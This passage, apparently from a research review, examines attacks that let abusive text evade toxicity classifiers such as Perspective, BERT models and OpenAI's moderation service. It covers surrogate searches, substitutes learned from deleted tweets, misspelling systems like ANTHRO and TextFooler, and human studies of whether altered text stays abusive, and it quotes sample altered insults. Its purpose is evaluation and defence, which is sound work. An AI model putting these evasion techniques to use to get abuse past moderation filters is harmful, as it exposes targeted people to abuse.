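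On tweets, the program succeeded 34 per cent of the time when it could choose only from each word's five nearest neighbours, and 67 per cent of the time when it could choose from 20. The additional neighbours are less similar to the original word, so some of the additional successes probably come from a change in meaning. The paper reports no human ratings, so we can't tell how many. Its automatic constraints are a poor replacement for such ratings, since they let "wild" and "child" through. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) similarly found that some kinds of invalid substitution are hard to detect by comparing word embeddings.

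Abusive text may still keep its meaning when altered more often than other text. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that crowd-workers still rated as toxic about 81 per cent of the abusive texts that had been altered enough to fool a classifier, while altered reviews and climate-change tweets kept their original sentiment only about half the time. A toxic comment often contains several insults, and a milder insult can still be toxic, whereas changing one adjective can turn a negative review into a positive one. These figures cover misspellings as well as word substitutions, and texts rated as still toxic may be less toxic than the originals.

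### Learning substitutes from deleted tweets

Rusert and colleagues looked for substitute words that would keep a text offensive. They reasoned that people who post abuse have already found words that classifiers miss, and that some of their tweets are deleted after users or human moderators notice them. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that existing classifiers labelled offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include abuse that the classifiers had missed, though they acknowledge that some tweets may have been deleted for other reasons.

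They then took word embeddings that other researchers had trained on two billion tweets and trained them further on this collection. If people use an evasive word in the same contexts as the insult it stands for, further training moves the two words' embeddings closer together. To check this, they listed the 20 nearest neighbours of each of 59 offensive words. On average, the first neighbour that evaded Perspective was 11th in the list before the further training and third afterwards.

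An attacker who sent a platform dozens of versions of the same insult might attract attention. Rusert and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker runs the search on a surrogate, a different classifier that stands in for the platform's own, and sends the platform only the finished tweet. The program replaces the most important word with each of its 20 nearest neighbours in turn, starting with the most similar, and stops when the surrogate no longer labels the tweet offensive. If none of them works, it keeps the one that lowers the surrogate's score most and moves on to the next word.

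The targets were two classifiers based on BERT, MIDAS (a combination of three older neural networks), Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, and a simple list of offensive words. All except the word list also served as surrogates for the others. The test set contained 240 offensive tweets, and accuracy is the share of them that a classifier recognised. The table gives the results for the embeddings trained on deleted tweets, with drops in accuracy shown in percentage points.

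| Target | Accuracy before attack | Average drop | Range across surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61% | 26 | 18–39 |
| vradivchev (BERT) | 69% | 37 | 29–46 |
| MIDAS | 66% | 29 | 28–30 |
| Perspective | 68% | 27 | 23–31 |
| Word list | 54% | 16 | 13–19 |

The share of offensive tweets that the four stronger classifiers recognised fell by between 11 and 46 percentage points across all versions of the attack, including a less effective one that ranked words differently. Perspective's share fell from 68 per cent by an average of 27 points, a loss of about 40 per cent of the offensive tweets it had recognised. On a second test set, where the four had recognised at least 93 per cent of offensive tweets, their shares fell by between 33 and 69 points.

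The two BERT classifiers share a design but differed sharply, which Rusert and colleagues attribute to how each prepares its text. The weaker one, vradivchev, deletes common words such as "the" and "not" before classifying, which leaves it less context to use when the attack changes the insult.

When the surrogate used to choose the substitutes was also the target classifier, accuracy fell almost to zero. Many substitutes that fool one classifier therefore do not fool another, which suggests that they depend partly on quirks of a particular model and partly on weaknesses that the models share.

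Training the embeddings on deleted tweets made the substitutions more effective against only one classifier, NULI. With the original Twitter embeddings, Perspective lost an average of 29 points and MIDAS lost 32, both slightly more than with the specially trained ones. The main advantage of the substitutes from deleted tweets may be that they preserve more of the offence, but the researchers asked people to rate only these substitutes, so there are no ratings of the others for comparison.

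Crowd-workers rated 50 altered tweets from the second test set, with the majority of three judges deciding each rating. They found 70 per cent of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74 per cent of the originals. They judged that 62 per cent had the same meaning as the original and another 34 per cent had partly the same meaning. In one of the partial matches, "a shameless pig" had become "a self-promotion baboon". With only 50 tweets, the true share that keeps its full meaning could plausibly be from about 50 to 75 per cent. The crowd-workers judged meaning in general and were not asked whether the tweets were as offensive as before. People can reasonably disagree about whether "baboon" is as offensive as "pig".

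Many of the learned substitutes are also misspellings. The nearest neighbour of "despicable" after the further training was "dispicable", and the program replaced "fake" in one tweet with "phising". Rusert and colleagues argue that simple preprocessing can stop attacks that alter spacing or use look-alike characters, but not theirs. Yet a spelling corrector would probably undo "dispicable". The study's results therefore don't show whether a classifier failed because it couldn't read a misspelt word or because it didn't recognise a correctly spelt word as an insult.

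### A surrogate attack with letters

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) had already used a surrogate against Perspective. They changed letters instead of words, which avoids the problem of milder synonyms. They trained their own classifier on the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had published. Because they could inspect this classifier, they could calculate which letter change would do most to make it misclassify a comment. They then trained a second neural network to imitate these choices, so that it could alter new comments without repeating the calculation. On their own classifier, this network needed an average of five letter changes to flip the label of a toxic comment, compared with 56 for random changes.

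The researchers altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored them below 0.5, then submitted them to Perspective. The average Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain. By this measure, 42 per cent of the comments moved from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic. Some scores fell much further. Changing two letters in the last word of "This article sucks" lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.22.

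Five annotators judged 87.6 per cent of the altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8 per cent of the unaltered ones. The altered comments came from a separate sample, not the 136 used in the Perspective test, and were produced by another version of the network. That version typically needed more letter changes, so the comments sent to Perspective were probably at least as easy to read. This is better evidence that the abuse survived than Rusert and colleagues have for their substitutes, but the changes were misspellings, so it remains unclear whether the classifier could read the words.

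### HateBench

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, compared misspellings, substitutions and paraphrases on the same texts and asked whether each altered version was still as hateful. They had six large language models write about 34 identity groups, such as religions and nationalities, and labelled 7,838 of the resulting texts by hand as hateful or not. After testing eight classifiers on these texts, they attacked the two best, OpenAI's moderation service and an open model called TweetHate, together with Perspective. They used 120 hateful texts that all three had recognised. (The definition they cite for Perspective is of attacks on someone's identity, so they seem to have used its score for such attacks instead of its general toxicity score.)

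The study applied five attacks. DeepWordBug misspells important words, TextBugger mixes typos and synonyms, PWWS takes synonyms from a thesaurus, and TextFooler substitutes words that are close in a word embedding and fit the context. In the fifth, a paraphrase attack, the language model BLOOMZ-3B rewrote the whole text under instructions to keep its meaning.

Three of the researchers then judged whether 30 altered texts for each combination of attack and classifier were "equivalently hateful", meaning that the text was hateful and still targeted the same group. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of altered texts judged equivalently hateful, both in per cent.

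| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 87.5 | 75.8 / 81.0 |
| TextBugger | 84.9 / 84.6 | 83.3 / 88.5 | 78.3 / 100.0 |
| PWWS | 93.3 / 71.4 | 90.3 / 83.3 | 88.3 / 76.9 |
| TextFooler | 96.6 / 73.3 | 97.4 / 92.6 | 97.5 / 85.7 |
| TextFooler, identity words protected | 85.2 / 95.4 | 95.5 / 96.2 | 95.2 / 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 82.4 / 34.8 | 93.9 / 44.4 | 83.3 / 39.1 |

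TextFooler had the highest success rate on every classifier, but on Perspective about a quarter of its altered texts were no longer equally hateful. Shen and colleagues found that this happened mainly because TextFooler replaced words for identity groups. The classifiers give these words a lot of weight, so TextFooler often picks them first, and replacing one can leave a text that attacks nobody or a different group. A text that attacks a different group is still hate speech, so a classifier that passes it is wrong. The researchers' strict criterion excludes such cases and may therefore slightly understate how often the classifiers were wrong.

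When Shen and colleagues stopped TextFooler from changing identity words, its success rate on Perspective fell from 96.6 to 85.2 per cent, but the share of rated texts judged equally hateful rose from 73.3 to 95.4 per cent. If the rated texts are typical of the successful ones, multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of how often an attack evades the classifier with a text that is just as hateful. This estimate is 71 per cent for the unrestricted attack and 81 per cent for the restricted one, despite the latter's lower success rate. The restricted attack also has the higher estimate on the other two classifiers.

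TextFooler provides stronger evidence against the classifiers than any misspelling does, because it substitutes real words, but its sentences can be awkward. Shen and colleagues give "assurance" as an example of a synonym for "trustworthy", although the two words are different parts of speech. A text altered this way may be as hateful as before and still be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

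### Why most of the paraphrases do not count

The paraphrase attack had about the same success rate as the others, but the researchers judged fewer than half of its paraphrases to be as hateful as the original text: 34.8 per cent of those that targeted Perspective, 44.4 per cent for OpenAI's service and 39.1 per cent for TweetHate. Multiplying the attack's 82.4 per cent success rate on Perspective by the 34.8 per cent judged equally hateful reduces it to about 29 per cent. In most of the remaining successes, the text had changed enough that a low score could be correct.

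The attack's search method may make this worse. The attack sent Perspective an average of 19 queries per text, so it apparently tried several paraphrases before finding one that scored low enough. Paraphrases that have lost the hatred are more likely to score low, so a search that stops at the first low score will tend to select harmless ones. The word-level attacks carry the same risk, but it is smaller because they change only about a tenth of the words. A better language model than BLOOMZ-3B, which is small by current standards, might write more faithful paraphrases, but the search would still favour milder ones unless someone checked the results.

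The paraphrases that did stay hateful still matter because they are fluent and correctly spelt, people find them as hateful as the originals, and the classifier passes them. There are few of them, however. The figure of 34.8 per cent for Perspective, for instance, is consistent with 8 texts out of 23, which is enough to show that such failures occur but not to measure how common they are.

### Copies that agree on ordinary text

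Shen and colleagues also tested surrogates, but unlike Rusert and colleagues they trained theirs to copy the target. They trained a RoBERTa model on Perspective's answers to thousands of texts. The copy matched Perspective's label on 95.5 per cent of held-out texts. They then ran TextFooler on the copy and sent each finished text to Perspective once. Almost all the altered texts evaded the copy, but only 47 per cent evaded Perspective, compared with 97 per cent when TextFooler ran directly on Perspective. For OpenAI's service the figure was 33 per cent.

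Two classifiers can therefore agree on nearly all ordinary texts and still fail on different altered ones. Agreement on ordinary texts, which the usual test of a classifier also measures, was in this case a poor predictor of how two models would treat unusual wording.

### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with the original 120 texts, a fresh sample of 120 from the same dataset, and 120 texts from a new dataset. The new dataset was too large to label by hand, so they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label its texts as hateful or not. Human raters judged whether the altered texts were as hateful as the originals, but they rated only ten texts for each combination of attack and classifier.

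For every attack except paraphrase, they judged 70 to 100 per cent of the altered texts equally hateful, which is close to the original range of 71.4 to 100 per cent. For paraphrase, they judged 3 out of 10 texts equally hateful for Perspective, 7 for OpenAI's service and 8 for TweetHate. The figure for Perspective is close to the original 34.8 per cent, while the other two are much higher. With ten texts each, chance or differences in how strict the raters were could explain much of the difference. Five of the ten paraphrases for Perspective no longer targeted the same group. Becker and colleagues suspect that safety training made BLOOMZ-3B tone the texts down.

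On the original texts, the success rates for Perspective and TweetHate were mostly within one or two percentage points of those Shen and colleagues had reported. On the fresh sample they were lower, by 3 to 9 points for Perspective. Becker and colleagues found a fault in how the original texts were selected that may have made the attacks look more successful. Shen and colleagues had chosen texts that scored above 0.055 on OpenAI's service, but counted an attack as successful when the score was below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37, so they counted as evasions before anyone altered them. This fault directly affects only the results for OpenAI's service, so the lower rates for Perspective must have another cause, such as chance differences between two small samples.

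OpenAI had since replaced the moderation service that Shen and colleagues attacked. On the original 120 texts, most attacks succeeded less often against the newer version, by about 5 percentage points on average. The success rate of TextFooler with identity words protected fell from 95.5 to 82.5 per cent, while the unrestricted version's rose slightly, from 97.4 to 99.1 per cent. Becker and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted attack often succeeds by removing mention of the group, in which case the newer service may be right to allow the text. They rated 7 of the 10 texts from the unrestricted attack as equally hateful, compared with all 10 from the restricted one.

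## Do people still read the altered text as abusive?

A low score for an altered insult is a mistake only if people still read the text as an insult. Many studies of evasion assume that they do. HateBench and its replication checked, but their raters judged at most 30 texts for each combination of attack and classifier. Psychologists have studied more thoroughly how people read altered words, but they used sentences about everyday matters that contained no abuse.

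### What swapped letters cost a reader

In the early 2000s, a message spread online claiming that Cambridge researchers had found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter for reading. No such research existed, so Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) ran an experiment, reported in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. In the altered sentences, the experimenters swapped letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40 per cent of all the words.

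| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said they had not understood a few of the words. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge adds that people often do not notice swaps inside a word.

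These figures give a rough estimate of the delay for each altered word. At 255 words a minute, a word takes 235 milliseconds on average, and the average rises to 264 with inner letters swapped. If the altered words caused the whole delay, each one added about 70 milliseconds, or about 330 when the swap was at the beginning of the word. One or two altered insults in a comment would therefore delay a reader by less than a second.

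Classifiers and people are sensitive to different changes. Swapping the middle letters of "idiot" to make "idoit" is the kind of change that slows people least, but it leaves a simple character-based model with only one of the word's ten runs of two or more letters, "id".

People have far more trouble when wrong letters replace the right ones. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues summarise, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones ("pncblem" for "problem"). It tripled when the inner replacements looked nothing like the originals ("prkylem"), and quadrupled when such replacements came at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Readers also understood less in the last two cases. A program that tries replacement letters at random can therefore produce a word that neither the classifier nor the reader recognises.

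According to the eye-tracking research reviewed in *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, people identify words with swapped letters more easily in a meaningful sentence than in isolation, and swaps at the beginning disrupt rare words more than common ones. "Idiot" and "stupid" are common words and often follow phrases such as "you are such an", so they should be easier to recover than a rare insult in a two-word comment.

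### Digits for letters, and spelling by sound

Replacing letters with similar-looking digits seems to hinder readers very little. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras tested this in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* using masked priming, which measures the earliest stage of word recognition. A string of characters appears for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice, followed by a target. Participants press a button to indicate whether the target is a real word. They answer sooner if the brief string has already led them to start recognising that word.

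The targets were Spanish words of six to eight letters, such as "MATERIAL", and the digit versions replaced at least three of the letters. In the first experiment, 28 students took 655 milliseconds to respond after the digit version, 651 after the word itself, and 668 after a version with unrelated letters in the same positions. In the second, 24 students took 563, 558 and 607 milliseconds for the same three conditions. They took 599 after digits that did not resemble the missing letters, so the benefit comes from the resemblance. None of the students already knew this kind of spelling. Nobody consciously read the digit versions, so the experiments do not show how easily people read a whole sentence written this way.

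Readers can also recognize a word by its sound. In *Word Identification in Reading Proceeds From Spelling to Sound to Meaning*, Van Orden, Johnston and Hale (1988) showed students a category, such as "an article of clothing", and asked whether a string of letters belonged to it. The students wrongly accepted misspellings that sound like a member, such as "SUTE", much more often than misspellings that look equally similar but sound different, such as "SURT". They accepted these sound-alikes about as often as real words that sound like a member, such as "hare" for a part of the body. Coltheart, Patterson and Leahy, in *When a ROWS is a ROSE*, found the same effect with "JEAP" as a vehicle.

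The task requires people to think about meaning, so a misspelling that keeps the sound of an insult can evidently bring its meaning to mind. The rates do not measure how often this happens. In an earlier experiment, Van Orden's participants accepted words like "hare" on 18.5 per cent of trials, against 3 per cent for words that only looked similar. But they were trying to reject such words, whereas a commenter who writes "stoopid" wants the reader to make the connection. Brysbaert and Rastle (2005) note in *Masked phonological priming effects in English* that researchers have also disputed how much sound contributes to reading.

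### Spellings collected from real comments

Most attack programs make up their misspellings by rule. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead collected spellings that people had already used, on the assumption that writers choose alterations their readers will understand. Their system, ANTHRO, finds these spellings as follows:

1. It takes 18.3 million texts from nine datasets that contain a lot of offensive writing, including comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites.
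2. It gives each word a code for its sound. The code is based on Soundex, a system for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and replaces the other consonants with digits for groups of similar sounds, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO normally keeps the first two letters, and it treats look-alike characters, such as a zero and the letter "o", as the same.
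3. It groups the spellings that share a code. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.
4. To find alterations of a given word, it searches the word's group for spellings within a set number of single-character edits. "Dirrrty" is two insertions away from "dirty", so a limit of two includes it and a limit of one does not.

This produced more than 600,000 spellings, counting different capitalisations separately. The sound code and edit limit are only a rough guide to meaning. For example, "maim" and "mam" are in the same group although they are unrelated.

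Le and colleagues then attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. Like the word-substitution programs, ANTHRO started with the most important word and chose the spelling that lowered the score most. Averaged over the three datasets, it succeeded on 75 per cent of texts against BERT and 85 per cent against RoBERTa. TextBugger, which makes typos by rule, succeeded on 83 and 79 per cent. The BERT model ignored capital letters, which made many of ANTHRO's spellings useless against it. The paper's headline rates of 82.7 per cent for BERT and 90.7 per cent for RoBERTa are for an attack that could choose from both sets of alterations. The texts from that attack then went through programs that correct accents, look-alikes and spelling.

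The way the attack chose its alterations greatly affected Perspective's results. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and altered between a quarter and half of the words in each, using collected spellings chosen at random. What they call Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to between 0.90 and 0.82. When the combined attack chose the alterations, precision fell to 0.12. Since all the comments were toxic, this measure is presumably the share that Perspective still recognised. People who respell words without testing them against a classifier probably get results closer to the random ones.

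Le and colleagues tested whether people use the spellings that attack programs produce. They generated every alteration that four programs could make to certain offensive words, then searched for those alterations in real comments. For Reddit, they used five words and counted an alteration only if at least 50 different commenters had written it. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

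| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER (adds accents) | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because it took its spellings from comments on Reddit and news sites. The low figures for the other programs are more informative. Nearly half of TextBugger's alterations of five very common swear words were each used by fewer than 50 people on a site with billions of comments. When people use a spelling, that gives some reason to think others understand it. These alterations lack that support, though they may still be readable.

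Le and colleagues also compared the two programs directly. They showed judges toxic comments that both programs had successfully altered, each with its two altered versions. The judges chose which version better preserved the original's meaning and, in a separate task, which was more likely to have been written by a human. They could also answer that they were unable to decide. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour ANTHRO, crowd-workers gave it 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human likeness. Professional annotators with experience of hate speech gave similar scores of 0.75 and 0.70.

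TextBugger's typos included "dub" for "dumb" and "garage" for "garbage". These are real words with other meanings, so a classifier that labels them non-toxic may be correct. ANTHRO's equivalents were "dummb" and "gaarbage". The comparison shows that people prefer such spellings to TextBugger's typos. It doesn't show how many of ANTHRO's altered comments people would call abusive, because a judge can pick the better of two versions even when both have lost some of the original meaning.

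### Judges who could see the original

Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, used ANTHRO's spellings to build a test set that people checked. They took comments that Jigsaw's raters had marked as toxic, used a BERT model to find the word that most affected each comment's score, and replaced only that word. They sorted the replacements into five types: repeated characters ("stuppppid"), missing characters ("stupd"), symbols or digits in place of letters, irregular capitals, and capitals that spell a second word, as in "repubLIEcans".

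Five crowd-workers assessed each of the resulting 2,120 sentences. They had to click on the altered word and rate how well it could stand in for the original. Ye and colleagues discarded the tasks in which workers clicked on the wrong word, which left 1,707 sentences, and kept the 1,339 (78.4 per cent) that the workers rated highly. The workers accepted 88.8 per cent of the sentences whose capitals spelled out a second word, but rejected over 30 per cent of those with missing characters or symbols.

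The workers always saw the clean sentence beside the altered one, which almost certainly made the alterations seem easier to read than they are. Someone who sees "That is a dub idea" next to "That is a dumb idea" will match the two words at once. A reader who comes across only the altered sentence in a comment section has to notice that something is wrong and work out that the intended word is "dumb". The workers could skip these steps and only had to judge whether one known word could represent another. Knowing the intended word also makes it hard to imagine how the altered sentence reads to someone who doesn't know it.

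The workers' instructions may have had the opposite effect on some sentences, because they taught workers to reject alterations that people were unlikely to write, such as "coll" for "cool", even though most readers would understand them. The rating question also combined similarity of meaning, similarity of sound and the ability to evade hate speech detection. The 78.4 per cent figure is therefore the share of alterations that workers found acceptable by this combined standard, and is not an estimate of how many sentences people would read as abuse.

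With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective classified 81.4 per cent of the clean sentences and 67.2 per cent of the altered ones as toxic. It was the weakest of the classifiers on clean text but the strongest on altered text, ahead of a BERT model at 55.7 per cent. By 2022, Perspective also gave high scores to two of the sentences that had evaded it in 2017, with 0.88 for the one containing "idiiot" and 0.86 for the one containing "mo.ron". Everyday respellings still lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the experimenters altered only one word per sentence and didn't search for the spelling that would lower Perspective's score the most. Because the respellings weren't optimised, this drop is better evidence about ordinary comment sections than the much larger drops in optimised attacks.

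### Word substitutions that readers do not accept

The largest studies of how people read substituted words used film and business reviews, and the raters judged whether each review was positive or negative.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They criticised earlier studies for asking people how "similar" two texts were, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. In one of its successful attacks, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which keeps much of the wording but loses the praise.

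Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether changes to a text preserved its meaning. They proposed 4 as the minimum for a valid alteration. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. They then made TextFooler's automatic checks stricter and added a grammar checker. They used further human ratings to decide how similar a substitute had to be.

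| Reviews | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Stricter checks raised the ratings to about 4 and reduced the success rate from over 80 per cent to under 20. When Morris and colleagues removed only the check on similarity between words, the success rate rose again to between 53 and 87 per cent. An automatic check strict enough to exclude most bad substitutes also excludes many good ones, so the rate of valid successes probably lies between the strict and the original figures.

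Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested people in conditions closer to those of an ordinary reader. They had 378 people judge texts altered by nine word-substitution programs. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and never both versions of the same review. Participants labelled 71.86 per cent of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 88.78 per cent of the unaltered ones.

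Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28 per cent of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also gave the "wrong" label to 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

People correctly labelled between 84 and 88 per cent of the reviews altered by four of the programs, including TextFooler. They did not do significantly better on unaltered reviews. For two other programs, BAE and CLARE, they labelled only 55 per cent correctly, when guessing would give 50. Both programs use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, as ToxicTrap did when it replaced an insult with "child".

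People also suspected that a computer had altered 60 per cent of the altered reviews and 21 per cent of the unaltered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat an attack as ineffective if readers notice it, which makes sense for fake news or phishing, where the writer needs to be believed. But an abusive message like "You are an idiiot" still insults the recipient, even if they can see that someone changed the spelling to get past a filter.

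The failure rates for reviews probably overstate how often abuse loses its label when altered. The TCAB ratings showed that altered abuse keeps its label more often than altered reviews do, though it may become milder.

### When readers disagree about the original

People often disagree about whether the original text is abusive, though the premise that they find both versions equally abusive assumes they agree. Trained annotators of the British election tweets, for example, applied the same definition and reached very different totals.

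Disagreement among raters can make an alteration seem to remove abuse when it changed nothing. If 60 per cent of people would call a comment toxic, and a study takes the majority vote of three raters, the chance that at least two of them call it toxic is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. If one panel rates the original as toxic and a second panel rates an altered version that reads exactly the same, the second panel will reach the opposite verdict 35 per cent of the time. For a comment that 90 per cent of people find toxic, the figure is only 3 per cent. Human checks are therefore much more reliable for blatant insults than for borderline comments. A study should compare the share of raters who object to each version, because a majority vote hides most of this information.

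Recognising some alterations also depends on what the reader knows. The judges in the ANTHRO study said they relied partly on their own experience of Reddit and YouTube to decide whether a spelling looked natural, and people without that experience might have chosen differently. Coded terms depend even more on the reader's knowledge. Suppose the members of a forum agree to call a group they despise "the gardeners". Members would read "The gardeners are moving into our street" as hostile, while outsiders would read it as news about the neighbours. The term is spelled correctly and doesn't sound like an insult, so neither a spelling corrector nor a search like ANTHRO's would find it.

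If a comment replaces an abusive word with a forum's code word, ordinary crowd-workers would rate it as harmless, and researchers who relied on those ratings would conclude that the substitution had removed the abuse. Raters from the forum, or from the group under attack if it had learned the code, would rate the comment as abusive. A low score from a classifier matches the crowd-workers' ratings. The crowd-workers presumably understand what abuse is and just don't know how one forum uses a word, so this kind of evasion is weak evidence that a classifier has a different concept of abuse.

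Other alterations add an insult. "Republicans" is a neutral word, but someone who writes "repubLIEcans" is accusing them of lying, so the altered version is more abusive than the original. When Ye and colleagues tested spelling correctors, they converted the text to lower case, which removes the accusation.

### A fairer test of human readers

A better test would randomly divide raters into two groups and show one group the original comments and the other the altered versions, without telling them which words had changed. Both groups would answer the same question as the classifier's own raters, on the same scale, and the difference between their answers would measure how much abuse the alteration removed. The test would also need to include harmless comments with the same kinds of alteration, or raters could learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse.

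Existing studies meet some of these conditions. Dyrmishi and colleagues hid the originals in the first part of their questionnaire, but asked about sentiment. Gil and colleagues asked about toxicity, and their annotators' ratings of misspelt and unaltered comments differed by only about two percentage points. This is the most direct evidence so far that people still read misspelt abuse as abusive. For word substitutions and paraphrases, the best ratings come from HateBench, but its raters had to know which group the original attacked to judge whether the altered text was "equivalently hateful".

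Such a test would also need far more texts than most studies have used. If people call 90 per cent of the original comments toxic and 85 per cent of the altered ones, a study with independent samples needs about 680 comments of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Using the same comments in both versions reduces that number because it cancels out some of the variation between comments, but a study of 10 or 30 texts would still detect only very large losses of meaning.

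## What do classifiers wrongly flag or overlook without any attack?

Errors on ordinary comments can also reveal shortcut features, and because nobody has altered these comments, there is no question of whether an alteration changed their meaning. A classifier that relies on words that usually accompany abuse is likely to flag harmless comments that contain them and overlook abuse that doesn't.

The toy model can wrongly flag harmless text and overlook insults. If words without a stated weight count for 0, it scores "He called me an idiot" at 0.88 (z = −2 + 4 = 2), although the writer is only reporting an insult. It scores "You have the wit of a doorstop" at 0.15, the same as "You are an idiiot", although the first contains no misspelling.

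### Negated insults and friendly swearing

Hosseini and colleagues also reversed the meaning of Jigsaw's nine example sentences, usually by adding "not". A sentence ending "you're an idiot" scored 84 per cent, and it still scored 73 when changed to "you're not an idiot". The nine negated sentences scored between 65 and 84 per cent, on average only 9 points less than the originals. Misspelling the insults, for example by doubling a letter in "idiot", had lowered the same sentences' scores by an average of 72 points.

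The toy model behaves in the same way. Suppose "not" has a weight of −0.4, because it is slightly more common in harmless comments. For "You are not an idiot", z = −2 + 0.3 − 0.4 + 4 = 1.9, and the score is 0.87, compared with 0.91 for "You are an idiot". Changing the weight to −2.5 would lower the score to 0.45, but it would also lower the score of "You are an idiot, not a genius" to 0.45. A model that only adds up the weights of single words cannot tell which word "not" applies to, though a transformer can, at least in principle.

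Gröndahl and colleagues tested the opposite change by adding a common swear word to friendly or neutral sentences. Perspective's score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, for "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77, and for "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. Few people would leave a discussion because someone swore in a compliment about food, but some raters may consider any swearing rude, and Jigsaw's instructions counted rude comments as toxic. The test also covered only a handful of sentences.

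They also tested five of their rebuilt hate speech classifiers on tweets that raters had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four classified between 60 and 77 per cent of these tweets as hateful. The fifth did better only because so many of the words were outside its vocabulary.

### Testing a classifier on someone else's data

A shortcut that works in one collection of comments may not work in another, so Gröndahl and colleagues tested classifiers on datasets not used to train them. A character-based classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on other Wikipedia comments, but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three sets of tweets. These scores are F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, so they differ from the paper's F1 scores for the hateful class alone.

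The score of a word-based network trained on tweets fell from 0.70 to 0.11 when it was tested on Wikipedia comments. Only about 12 per cent of those comments were personal attacks, so a classifier that labelled every comment an attack would also score about 0.11.

When the researchers retrained four model designs on each dataset, all four performed about equally well, scoring between 0.78 and 0.87 on three of the datasets. The choice of training data therefore mattered much more than the choice of model.

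Unreliable cues could explain the collapse, but the datasets also had different targets. Raters looked for personal attacks in the Wikipedia comments and for racism and sexism in one set of tweets, while another set covered hatred of refugees and Muslims. A classifier trained to find racism can miss a personal attack on a Wikipedia editor and still do what it was trained to do. The cross-dataset test can't separate the effect of unreliable cues from that of different definitions.

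### The matched pairs in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a test made of 3,728 short sentences whose labels few people would dispute. It uses a single definition of hate speech: abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or a nationality, or at people for belonging to one. The sentences are divided into 29 sets, 18 hateful and 11 harmless, and each set checks one ability. Five annotators judged every sentence, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.

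Each harmless sentence is a slightly edited version of a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to "immigrants" will give both the same label and get one wrong. Other harmless examples quote a hateful sentence in full and condemn it, so a classifier has to use the words around the quotation to label them correctly.

The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences that three systems wrongly flagged. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective and a BERT classifier trained on about 25,000 tweets. They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for attacks on identity with a threshold of 0.5. The Llama-3 figures come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which averaged the language model's errors over several definitions of hate speech.

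| Harmless sentences | BERT | Perspective | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87 | 96 | 37 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | 73 | 84 | 94 |
| Criticism that refers to hate without quoting it | 71 | 82 | 80 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 61 | 72 | 71 |
| Positive statements about a group | 78 | 46 | 15 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 79 | 16 | 8 |
| Swearing without hate | 1 | 2 | 6 |
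| Abuse of an individual ("You make me sick") | 72 | 15 | 62 |

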